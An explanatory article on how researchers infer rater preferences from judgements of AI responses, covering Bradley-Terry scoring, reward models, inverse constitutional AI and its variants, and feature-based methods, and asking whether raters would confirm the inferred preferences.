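# Inferring user preferences from judgements of AI responses, and whether users confirm them

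## What a judgement of a finished response records

Companies that build AI assistants routinely show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, or show one answer and ask for a score. The choice or score is a judgement, and the person who makes it is a rater. Developers use large collections of judgements to train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and the operators of public leaderboards use them to rank models. A judgement records what the rater prefers but not why. Researchers have therefore built methods that use a collection of judgements to produce written guesses about what the raters favour, such as "this person favours concise answers". Each guess is called an inferred preference. In the best-known method, inverse constitutional AI, a language model proposes rules that might explain the choices, and the researchers keep those that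 reproduce the choices.

An inferred preference can be right in two senses. It may predict what the rater will choose next, or the rater may agree that it is theirs. One can easily be true without the other, partly because a single judgement contains so little information.

### Comparisons and ratings

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) says that a pairwise comparison usually consists of a prompt, two model responses and a mark on the response that the rater thought better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with such data, describes some interfaces that also record how much better one response is, on a scale of five or eight steps. Developers have often reduced these answers to "A" or "B" before training. Lambert warns that the chosen response need not be correct, because the rater only preferred it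 to the alternative and both may have been wrong.

A rating scores a single response, for example from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down. The rater has to judge the response against some standard, and standards differ from person to person. For this reason Chatbot Arena, a public website, relies on comparisons. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site and describe it in *Chatbot Arena*, thought it too hard to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric.

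Users' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Among fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. They explain this with a simple model in which a voter sees two answers of quality q_A and q_B and rejects both when the better one falls below a threshold r. Raising r makes the voter reject more pairs but doesn't change how the two answers rank.

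Chen and his co-authors couldn't see the text of the prompts or answers, so they controlled for harder questions using labels such as language and difficulty. Still, the rise also appears when they follow the same voter identifier on the same pair of models, which makes a change in the voters the more likely explanation. This is a concern for anyone who infers preferences from ratings, because a thumbs down from 2024 may reflect higher expectations, whereas the same rating a year earlier reflected a poor answer.

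Comparisons avoid most of that problem but have others. Lambert mentions raters who give too much weight to the opening of a response, and judgements that favour long answers, certain formatting or agreement with the user's opinions. These biases aren't visible in a single record, because a choice for the longer answer looks the same whether the rater wanted the extra detail or took length as a sign of effort.

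### Turning choices into scores

To train or rank models, developers convert the choices into numbers, usually with a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Give response A a score a and response B a score b. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the logistic function of the difference a − b. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of zero gives 50%.

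In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, which is typically a language model that developers have modified to output one number per response. They adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a less expected choice changes the scores more. The developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

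A leaderboard scores each model rather than each response, but the arithmetic is the same. Chiang and colleagues fit Bradley-Terry scores to Arena votes. By January 2024, they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million about a year later.

AlpacaEval, another common benchmark, uses a language model as the judge instead of a crowd. For each of 805 fixed instructions, the judging model compares the tested system's response with one from a baseline system. The system's win rate is the average probability that the judging model prefers its responses. The instructions come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which also collected judgements from people. One set of these, 648 pairs with four raters on each, is now used to test methods that infer preferences. In AlpacaFarm, people agreed with one another on about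 66% of pairs, where coin flips would give 50%. This low agreement limits how well any single account of "what raters want" could reproduce their judgements.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. Under the model, preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number represents the worth of each response, and only the difference between two such numbers affects the choice. The rater's identity doesn't matter. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

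For example, suppose two responses differ only in length, and the raters split into two equal groups, one that always prefers the shorter response and one that always prefers the longer. Half the votes go each way, so the fitted gap between the responses is zero and the predicted probability that either is preferred is 50%. Raters with no opinion about length would produce the same result.

A single number also omits an individual's reasons for a judgement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label used in training does not record which quality of the response decided the choice. If most of the winning responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the fitted reward model may credit detail or politeness everywhere, even where it did not affect the choice.

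### Written rules in place of labels

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, began partly as a response to this opacity. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that tens of thousands of human labels "do not shed much light on AI training objectives", since nobody can take in so many. They instead wrote a constitution, a short list of about ten principles, each of which is a written rule for choosing between two responses. Training starts with a model that answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, criticises each answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. The developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. This model then produces two responses to each prompt, and a language model judges which one fits a principle better. These judgements replace human judgements about harm in the training of the reward model, but Bai and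 his co-authors kept human judgements about helpfulness.

Constitutional AI uses principles to make choices, while inverse constitutional AI starts with the choices and searches for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them. Findeis and colleagues motivate the method with the gap described above, that neither a reward model nor a ranking can explain why a rater preferred one text to another.

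### Four choices and two explanations

Whether a list of choices can provide that explanation depends on which pairs the rater happened to see. Suppose a rater, Maria, has judged four pairs of answers to everyday questions.

| Pair | The response Maria chose | The response she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 words, polite | 60 words, curt |
| 2 | 90 words, polite | 75 words, curt |
| 3 | 210 words, polite | 120 words, curt |
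| 4 | 160 words, polite | 50 words, curt |

The rules "select the longer response" and "select the more polite response" each reproduce all four choices. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of recorded choices that a set of principles reproduces, so both rules score 100%. They would still score the same after a thousand more pairs in which the chosen response is both longer and more polite.

The Bradley-Terry formula does not help either. If we ignore how much longer or more polite the winner was, the gap between the two scores is a weight for length plus a weight for politeness. A rater who cares only about length might have weights of 2 and 0, one who cares only about politeness 0 and 2, and one who cares equally about both 1 and 1. The gap is 2 in each case, so the formula gives every one of Maria's choices a probability of 88%. The data determine only the sum of the weights. A common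 fitting procedure penalises large weights and would therefore give 1 and 1, which is not evidence that Maria cares equally about both.

In a fifth pair, a polite answer of 60 words faces a curt answer of 140 words, so the two rules now predict different choices. She picks the polite answer with a probability of 88% if she cares only about politeness, 12% if she cares only about length, and 50% if she cares equally about both. If she picks the polite one, that choice is about seven times as likely under the politeness rule as under the length rule. This is decent evidence but hardly proof, since people do not choose consistently, and it does little to rule out that she cares equally about both. A handful of pairs like the fifth would do more to distinguish these possibilities than any number like the first four.

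Choices between real responses are much harder to interpret, because the responses differ in far more than two ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that the standard Bradley-Terry approach treats all of these differences as equally plausible causes of a choice. People use background knowledge to rule out silly explanations. Told that a student chose Brown University over Penn State, nobody supposes that the student wanted the name that comes earlier in the alphabet. Background knowledge is less useful in Maria's case, because both of her candidate motives are believable.

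Length in particular can sway a judgement. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted one model to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. The judge was a language model, so these figures describe its bias, not people's. They then fitted a regression with separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and set the length term to zero to estimate what the verdict would be if both answers were equally long. The range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

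This regression is a statistical version of the fifth pair. It requires data in which length sometimes varies independently of the other things that matter, so it could not separate the effect of length from the effects of the others in Maria's first four choices.

### Four tests of an inferred preference

Researchers have four main ways to check an inferred preference, and each of them asks for something different:

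1. They plant a rule. They label pairs of responses according to a rule of their own, then see whether the method finds it from the labels. Findeis and colleagues did this with rules such as a preference for cats over dogs.
2. They predict new choices. They hold back some of the judgements, infer preferences from the rest and count how many of the held-back choices come out right.
3. They compare the inferred preference with a stated preference, which is what the rater says matters to them when asked directly, before seeing any inference.
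4. They show the rater a preference inferred from the rater's own judgements and ask whether it is theirs. A yes is confirmation.

Success with a planted rule shows that a method can find a rule where one exists. The rules that Findeis and his co-authors planted were simple, with three per dataset and ten pairs for each rule. Maria may have no rule at all, or she may weigh half a dozen things differently for recipes and for medical questions. A method can also predict choices correctly without finding the rule that produced them. Suppose that researchers had produced the four choices in the table by planting a politeness rule, and that a method returned "select the longer response". It would have missed the rule, but its predictions would stay perfect as long as the polite answers were also the long ones.

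The same example shows that a rule can predict a user's choices without the user confirming it. If Maria is told that she prefers long answers, she may say no. If she chose them for their politeness, she is right, however well the length rule has predicted her choices. But length could also sway her without her noticing, in which case she would sincerely reject an accurate description of her own behaviour. Her denial doesn't show which of these has happened, and the fifth pair would be better evidence.

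What Maria says unprompted about her preferences can be true and still fail to predict her choices. She might sincerely say that accuracy matters most to her, but if the two answers in each pair are equally accurate, or if she can't check them, accuracy won't determine which she chooses.

Asking people to state their preferences is a different test from asking them to confirm inferred ones, although both rely on what the rater says. Answers to an open question depend on what comes to mind. Few people would volunteer that they like answers which begin with the conclusion, though plenty might recognise the habit once somebody pointed it out. When asked to confirm an inference, people may agree too readily. Almost anyone would accept "you value clear and helpful answers", which is vague enough to fit either choice in nearly any pair. For Maria's yes to be strong evidence, the researchers would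 also have to show her some inferences drawn from another person's judgements and see whether she rejects them.

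## How inverse constitutional AI turns choices into principles

Maria's table allowed only two explanations because it described only the length and tone of each answer. Real responses come without such descriptions, so anyone inferring a preference from them must think up possible explanations before testing any. Findeis and colleagues have a language model propose these explanations. Many of its guesses are poor, so most of their method is sorting them.

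### The formal problem

They define the task as finding the constitution c that solves

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o is the list of original choices, and p_M(c) is the list of choices that a language model M makes on the same pairs when it follows the constitution c. The length |c| is the number of principles in the constitution. Agreement is the same as reconstruction accuracy, the percentage of pairs on which the two lists match.

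Without the limit n, a constitution could contain a separate rule for every comparison ("for the question about soup, select the 140-word answer") and reproduce all the choices without explaining them. Findeis and colleagues therefore describe the problem as compression, in which a short list of principles represents a large dataset with some loss of detail. They settled on five principles after trying several values on 30 comparisons that they had labelled using three rules of their own. On average, one principle reproduced 52% of the choices, three reproduced 75%, five 87% and ten 90%. Three principles are in theory enough for three rules, but only if the algorithm finds each rule exactly once.

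The formula also includes the model, M, so a constitution is the best one only for a particular model. If another model understands "concise" differently, the same constitution will lead to different choices. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons.

### From comparisons to candidate principles

Nobody can search through every possible list of five sentences, so Findeis and colleagues approximate the answer in five steps.

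The first step is to generate candidates. The researchers give a language model one comparison, with the rater's choice labelled, and prompt it to propose a few rules that might explain that choice. Each rule has to begin "Select the response that" and contain at most ten words. They run two prompts on every comparison. In one, they ask why the rater chose as they did. In the other, they say that the rater was looking for bad responses, to keep them away from users, and ask for rules that pick out something bad. This is untrue of most datasets, but they include it because a single prompt rarely produced both flattering and unflattering explanations in early trials. For Maria's first pair, the neutral prompt might give "select the response that is more polite", and the other might give "select the response that is needlessly long".

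Because the model is given one comparison at a time, it repeatedly produces nearly identical candidate principles. The second step groups these near-duplicates. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the candidates into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each candidate to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The third step keeps one randomly chosen candidate from each cluster and discards the rest.

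A smaller k saves money because it leaves fewer principles to test. But if k is too small, a good principle may share a cluster with several bad ones and drop out untested. Findeis and colleagues prefer to err towards more clusters and deal with leftover duplicates later.

The fourth step tests the principles with an annotator model, a language model used to determine which response each principle favours. The model receives a batch of principles and the two responses, labelled A and B, but not the rater's choice. For each principle it answers "A", "B" or, if the principle doesn't apply, "None". Batching is cheaper than testing principles one at a time, although the answer for one may influence the answer for the next. The researchers then compare these votes with the rater's choices and count the correct, incorrect and "None" votes for each principle.

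### Counting the votes

The fifth step uses those counts to choose the constitution. Suppose a dataset has 20 comparisons and five candidates have reached this stage.

| Select the response that... | Applies to | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives a concrete example | 8 | 6 | 2 | 40% | 75% | 4 |
| is longer | 20 | 12 | 8 | 100% | 60% | 4 |
| admits uncertainty | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15% | 100% | 3 |
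| is more formal | 16 | 7 | 9 | 80% | 44% | −2 |
| suggests a substitute for saffron | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 100% | 1 |

Coverage is the share of comparisons to which a principle applies. The rule about concrete examples applies to 8 of 20, or 40%. It is right on 6 of those 8, so its accuracy is 75% and its net score, correct minus incorrect, is 6 − 2 = 4. Findeis and colleagues drop any principle with coverage below 10%, which removes the saffron rule despite its perfect accuracy. They also drop principles that are wrong more often than right, such as the one about formality. They rank the rest by net score and keep the top n.

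With N comparisons, the net score equals N × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1). For the rule about examples, the score is 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4. The length rule gets the same score with an accuracy of only 60%, because it applies to every comparison. The rule about uncertainty matches the rater's choice every time it applies, but it ranks below both. If n were 2, the constitution would therefore omit it and include a mild tendency towards long answers.

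Principles can also score well by luck in small datasets. A principle that has nothing to do with the rater's choices and votes on 8 comparisons will get at least 6 right about 14% of the time, so around 14 of 100 such candidates would do at least as well as the rule about concrete examples. Real candidates have an added advantage, because the model wrote each one to explain a particular comparison and the candidate will usually get that one right. The minimum coverage removes principles with little support beyond that comparison, but only new judgements can show whether the others did well by more than luck.

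Scoring principles one at a time also ignores overlap between them. Maria's length rule and politeness rule would both enter the constitution, and a reader might conclude that she cares about both. Findeis and colleagues offer an optional last step that clusters the top candidates again and keeps the best from each cluster. This removes principles with similar wording, but it would keep both of Maria's rules, which mean different things and happen to produce the same votes. They say they kept the selection simple on purpose, and they suggest two extensions, a method that picks principles as a set and a regression that gives each one a weight.

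To measure reconstruction accuracy, the researchers need an executor, the model or rule that combines the principles into one final choice. They use a language model that reads the whole constitution and a pair of responses, then picks one of the two. They instruct it to follow the principles that apply and to choose at random if none do. The instructions don't cover conflicts between principles, so the model has to settle these in its own way. A principle that did well alone in the fourth step may therefore have little influence when combined with four others.

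### Which steps matter

Findeis and colleagues tested the value of each step by removing or changing it, using three small datasets with planted rules and AlpacaEval judgements with every label reversed. The planted rules were neutral (such as preferring cats over dogs), ones that language models already tend to follow (such as preferring truthful answers over false ones), or the reverse of rules that models tend to follow. The table shows average reconstruction accuracy over six runs.

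| Version | Neutral rules | Familiar rules | Familiar rules, reversed | AlpacaEval, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% | 66.4% |
| One principle from one neutral prompt | 82.2% | 89.4% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Five comparisons per prompt | 83.3% | 98.3% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Duplicates left in | 80.0% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| No testing or filtering | 51.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

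Removing the testing and filtering reduced accuracy by far the most, by between 23 and 53 points. In that version, the researchers filled the constitution with principles drawn at random from the clusters. Accuracy fell below chance on both reversed datasets, probably because a random constitution gives the executor little guidance, so it falls back on its own preferences, which are wrong by design when the labels are reversed. The language model's guesses about why people chose as they did are evidently of little use until checked against the choices.

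The other changes are harder to interpret. The full method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7 to 10 points between runs, so six runs are too few to establish a difference of three or four points. Using a single neutral prompt lowered accuracy by 22 points on the reversed rules, where the correct explanations are unflattering ones such as "select the response that lacks enthusiasm". One would expect this drop if the prompt about bad responses helps the model find such explanations, but the runs without that prompt varied enormously. Showing the model five comparisons at once raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the other two.

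Keeping duplicate principles lowered accuracy on the neutral rules but raised it on the familiar rules and on AlpacaEval. (These results follow the paper's table; its discussion swaps the neutral and familiar datasets.) Findeis and colleagues suspect that repeating a principle can help overcome a model's resistance to it. They still recommend removing duplicates, because a constitution without them is cheaper to produce and easier to read.

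Two runs on the same judgements can return different constitutions, because the method draws principles at random and language models don't always give the same answer. For one Chatbot Arena user, one run produced a principle about avoiding anachronisms, another about explaining a joke's wordplay, and a third about referring to specific scenes or characters. Findeis and colleagues relate this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which very different models fit the same data equally well. They conclude that a principle's fit with the choices doesn't show that the rater used it, though developers can still treat it as a warning of what a reward model might learn from the same choices.

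### Clustering the comparisons first

At about the same time, Kostolansky (2024) developed a method of the same name in a master's thesis, also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, but reversed the order of the steps. He clustered the comparisons first and then asked a language model for principles, hoping that each cluster would contain choices made for the same reason.

Kostolansky took 5,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to make its models less harmful, and tried two ways of turning each one into numbers. One was to embed a single text containing the conversation, both responses, the rater's choice and a request to describe the principle behind it. The other was to embed the chosen and rejected responses separately and subtract one embedding from the other. Researchers had earlier found that subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man" gives something like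 a direction for gender, and he hoped to find directions for preferences in the same way. For each cluster of embeddings, a language model read ten comparisons and wrote principles, and a second model applied them to 30 other comparisons from the same cluster.

The average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3%, depending on the settings. The best single cluster reached 83.3%, in a run with ten clusters that averaged 67%. But with only 30 comparisons per test, you would expect the best of ten clusters to score around 80% by luck, even if all ten had a true accuracy of 67%. Kostolansky also gave the result little weight, and thought that a few clusters happened to cover a topic on which one principle naturally fits most cases.

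His main finding was that the clusters followed conversation topics. For example, questions about weapons would end up together, whatever the raters had liked or disliked about the answers. He confirmed this with a test in which a language model relabelled 10,000 comparisons, half according to which response was less harmful and half according to which was more helpful. If the clusters had captured preferences, each would have held mostly one kind of label, but almost all contained a nearly even mix of the two.

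The planted labels were partly to blame. Some comparisons gave the model no basis for applying the rule, and in others the less harmful response was also the more helpful one, so either rule would have produced the same label. Kostolansky points out that human raters pose the same problem. He concludes in the thesis abstract that the clustering approach failed to extract a constitution. One alternative he proposed was to write a principle for each comparison first and then cluster the principles, which is the order that Findeis and colleagues use.

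### Scoring by likelihood

Kostolansky and Manyika, in *Iterative Interactive Inverse Constitutional AI*, replaced votes with a finer measure. A language model assigns a probability to any text that might follow a prompt. They computed how much more likely the preferred response was than the rejected one, once with the plain prompt and once with a principle added to it. The utility of a principle v for a prompt x is the change in this margin:

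U(v) = [P(chosen | x, v) − P(rejected | x, v)] − [P(chosen | x) − P(rejected | x)]

If the margin is −0.1 without the principle and 0.2 with it, the utility is 0.3. A vote would record only that the principle favoured the right response, whereas the utility also records by how much. However, researchers need access to the model's probabilities to calculate it, and companies don't always provide them. Kostolansky and Manyika used two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small and now very old model.

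They began with principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution and searched for better ones by combining, rephrasing and inventing principles, one prompt at a time. The adapted principles produced larger average margins than the full pool in every run, although the best principle for any particular prompt was usually a new one. Some of the new principles were useless as explanations. For a question about finding drug dealers, the best principle was a long instruction that contained the preferred answer word for word, which made that answer more likely without explaining why anyone preferred it. Either the ten-word limit or the minimum coverage in the method of Findeis and his co-authors would have ruled it out.

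### Better candidates

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, kept the five steps but objected to the quality of the principles guessed in the first step. Later steps only discard principles, so the final ones can be no better than the first guesses. In the paper's trial runs, many guesses were too narrow. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The coverage filter would remove this principle at the end, but by then it might have replaced a better one, because the third step picks from each cluster at random.

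They tried two remedies. The simpler one prompted for more general principles and selected the principle nearest to the centre of each cluster. The more elaborate version also grouped the comparisons before generating principles, as Kostolansky had done. For each comparison, it subtracted one response's embedding from the other's, but it used three embedding models, for content, style and sentiment. It then picked sets of three similar comparisons and prompted a language model for principles that would explain all three. In a test with planted rules, at least two of the three comparisons in each of the top five sets came from the same rule.

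Henneking and Beger measured reconstruction accuracy on held-out comparisons. As a control, they tried a constitution of irrelevant rules, such as a preference for cats over dogs.

| Constitution | Planted rules | UltraFeedback | Anthropic harmlessness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant rules | 62.5% | 46.95% | 56.6% |
| Original method | 92.0% | 71.2% | 60.65% |
| New prompt and central principle | 94.0% | 73.8% | 60.55% |
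| Similar comparisons grouped first | 93.0% | 76.2% | 60.75% |

Henneking and Beger report improvements in all three settings, but only the one on UltraFeedback is large enough to take seriously. The planted-rule test had 50 comparisons, so the gain from 92% to 94% is a single comparison. On the harmlessness data, the best version beat the original by a tenth of a point. The gain on UltraFeedback was five points, but the table gives only one figure per method, and in experiments by Findeis and his co-authors, accuracy often varied by more than five points between runs. UltraFeedback is also an easier test, because its scores come from a language model instead of people, and Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

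The most informative row is the control, which used rules about cats and dogs. On the harmlessness data, the only one of the three datasets with human judgements, these rules reproduced 56.6% of the choices, and the extracted constitutions added about four points. Most of the agreement with those raters therefore came from the judging model's own tendencies, and the 60.65% figure alone would make the constitution seem far more effective than it was. Henneking and Beger note that the two responses in this dataset often differ so subtly that people struggle to guess which one the rater preferred.

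They also had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each constitution for the planted-rule data resembled the true rules. The original method scored 5.0 and the grouped version 5.4. But the true rules scored only 5.8 when the model compared them with themselves, so the 0.4 difference is hard to interpret.

A simpler change, adding the numerical scores of both responses to the prompt that generates principles, did at least as well on UltraFeedback. It raised the accuracy of Henneking and Beger's simpler version from 73.8% to 76.8%. This suggests that reducing graded answers to "A" or "B" discards information about the reasons for a choice as well as its strength. None of these changes produces rules that depend on the request, such as "prefer detail for programming questions and brevity elsewhere". Henneking and Beger name this as a remaining weakness.

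Another way to deal with poor first guesses is to revise them. In ICAI+, a version of the method in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), a language model rewrites an inaccurate principle after seeing the comparisons that the principle predicted incorrectly.

### Rival explanations from a debate

The most recent variant, *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026), argues that one quick explanation per comparison misses too much. It applies the method to creative writing, where a reader may weigh originality against coherence, or style against plot. For each comparison, several personas debate, each giving its own reasons why one text is better, and the method then derives principles from these competing rationales.

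They also change how the principles lead to a choice, using a decision tree as the executor as well as a language model. A decision tree asks a series of questions, each chosen by the answer to the one before. It might first ask which story better fits the principle about originality, and turn to the principle about coherence only if both fit equally well. Readers can therefore see how the tree resolves conflicts between principles, which they can't when a language model reads five principles at once.

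Kingslin and colleagues report that their method predicted judgements better on average than earlier principle-based methods or prompting a model to deliberate. They tested it on two collections of judgements about creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench. A debate should make it more likely that the true reason is among the candidates. But a language model writes all the personas' arguments, and a longer list of plausible reasons still needs the same test against the recorded choices.

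### Who checked the principles

Findeis and colleagues, Kostolansky (both alone and with Manyika), and Henneking and Beger all used language models to test their principles, and none asked the raters who had made the choices whether the principles matched their preferences. Kingslin and colleagues report that annotators preferred their constitutions, but those annotators were also language models, so the result doesn't show that users confirm the principles.

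There are practical reasons not to consult the raters. The methods work on datasets that other people collected, sometimes years earlier. Chatbot Arena's users are anonymous, and UltraFeedback has no human raters. Grounded Constitutional AI, an extension in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), also uses people's reasons, but the original method needs only the raters' choices.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions "cannot claim to reconstruct an individual's true reasoning process", and their software displays a warning saying so with each constitution it produces. For a second Arena user, at least three of six runs returned the principle "Select the response that avoids abrupt or incomplete endings". This plausibly describes what that person likes, but nobody has asked them to confirm it.

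## Other methods for proposing and testing preference hypotheses

Inverse constitutional AI can only test explanations that a language model has proposed. Other researchers generate explanations in different ways. Some look for differences between responses before considering which response the user chose, others collect thousands of guessed reasons and merge them into a short list, and others study one user at a time and check each guess against that user's other work.

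### Finding the differences before looking at the choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first compare the responses without using the raters' choices. They embed each response as a list of 1,536 numbers and subtract response B's list from response A's. The resulting numbers represent how the two responses differ in meaning, but people can't interpret them. Kostolansky also tried subtracting embeddings, and his clusters mostly grouped comparisons by topic. Clustering puts each comparison into a single group, even though two responses usually differ in several ways at once.

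Movva and colleagues instead train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to represent each list of numbers with a few features from which it can roughly rebuild the list. They allow 32 features per dataset, of which only about four are active for a given pair. With so few features, each has to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs. Features can be positive or negative. For example, a feature for emojis is positive when response A has more of them, negative when B does, and zero when the feature doesn't apply. Sparse autoencoders usually don't allow negative values, but here that restriction produced duplicates, with one feature for emojis in A and another for emojis in B.

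The second step is to name the features, which so far are only numbers. The researchers take five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and prompt GPT-5 to describe what most clearly separates the two responses. They repeat this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. For each description, an annotator model labels 300 new pairs by which response fits it better, or as "neither". The researchers keep the description whose labels correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

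On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass across seven datasets. The test is fairly lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs, and the average correlation was 0.33. Many of the descriptions therefore match their features only loosely, and Movva and colleagues advise reading the examples behind a feature before relying on its description.

The raters' choices enter in the third step. For each feature, the researchers fit the formula

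P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. This is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, but the gap between the scores is now a sum of terms with a meaning. The weight β measures how strongly the feature goes with being chosen when the difference in length is held constant. For easier reading, they convert β into a change in win rate.

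The length term controls only for length, as in length-controlled AlpacaEval. The researchers fit one feature at a time, so if politeness and formality usually occur together, both will seem to explain the same choices. They say they can't be sure the features cause the choices.

### What a dataset could reveal and what raters express

The first two steps don't use the choices, so they show what a dataset can reveal. Movva and colleagues call the differences found in these steps measurable preferences, and use expressed preferences for the features that predict the choices. If the two responses in every pair were equally secular, no number of judgements would show whether raters favour religious advice. A preference can therefore be missing from a constitution because raters don't care or because they were never offered the option. A list of measurable preferences helps to distinguish these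 two cases.

Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and varied mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment's responses varied more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice, and came from one model prompted to write four responses with diverse values. Researchers can compare responses in this way before they pay anyone for judgements.

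The table below lists some of the expressed preferences. The last column gives the change in win rate when a response has the feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
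| PRISM | won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The result for sustainability shows how an inferred preference could predict choices and still be one that raters would reject. The inferred preference was a dislike of environmentally friendly advice, but 75% of the raters in Community Alignment described their politics as centre or left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, one user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake, which even someone who cares a lot about the environment might not want.

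This mistake is easy to make with this method because its features describe the responses but not the prompt, so they don't distinguish relevant mentions of sustainability from irrelevant ones. Adding information about the prompt barely improved predictions on average, although it helped on Anthropic's data.

### Predicting the choices

The researchers measure how well the model predicts raters' choices using AUC. This is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of being chosen in a comparison where the rater chose A than in one where the rater chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

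The features averaged 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data. If the reward model's score is treated as a practical ceiling, the features achieved on average 67% of the possible improvement over guessing. This ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on Anthropic's data, part of which had also been difficult for Kostolansky and for Henneking and Beger. The figures apply only to fairly subjective conversations, because the researchers tried to exclude questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding problems.

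They also compared their ten strongest features per dataset with ten principles from inverse constitutional AI. Across five datasets, 43 of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles significantly predicted the choices. When both sets were included in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant. Inverse constitutional AI did better in this joint test on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with eight significant principles to four features. On Chatbot Arena, its principles missed the dislike of refusals and the preference for headings and lists. The principles tended to be broad statements about clarity or directness.

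The net score in inverse constitutional AI, which favours rules that apply often, may be partly responsible. Sustainability comes up in 13% of Community Alignment pairs, and a rule against it would be right in roughly 67% of those. A rule that applied to every pair would rank just as high if it were right in 52% of them.

A count of significant features doesn't show whether any of them matters much in practice. Movva and colleagues tested this more directly with the feature for refusals on Chatbot Arena. They reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. The model's accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores didn't fall. The feature evidently identified judgements that affect what a model learns. The voters' reasons are still open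 to interpretation, since they may have wanted toxic content or simply disliked being refused.

Preferences found in a whole dataset can also be wrong for individuals. Most Community Alignment raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. When they adjusted only the weight for this preference for each rater, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, the AUC on the rater's other conversations rose by at most 1.1%.

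### Do the features match what raters wrote?

Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in their own words. The method never uses these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could compare them with the features. For 5,000 comparisons, they gave GPT-5 the explanation and the four active features, and asked whether the rater had mentioned any of those features. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when they substituted four random inactive features.

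One rater wrote that a list made a bike route easier to read, which matched a feature for lists. Another picked the most structured plan for a story, but the strongest feature was about time management, presumably because the plan gave a running time for each scene. GPT-5 judged that this feature didn't match.

The 27-point gap is weaker evidence than it appears because the prompt instructed GPT-5 to ignore direction. A feature described as "does not discuss AI" would therefore match a rater who enjoyed discussion of AI. A match shows only that the feature and the rater's preference involve the same subject.

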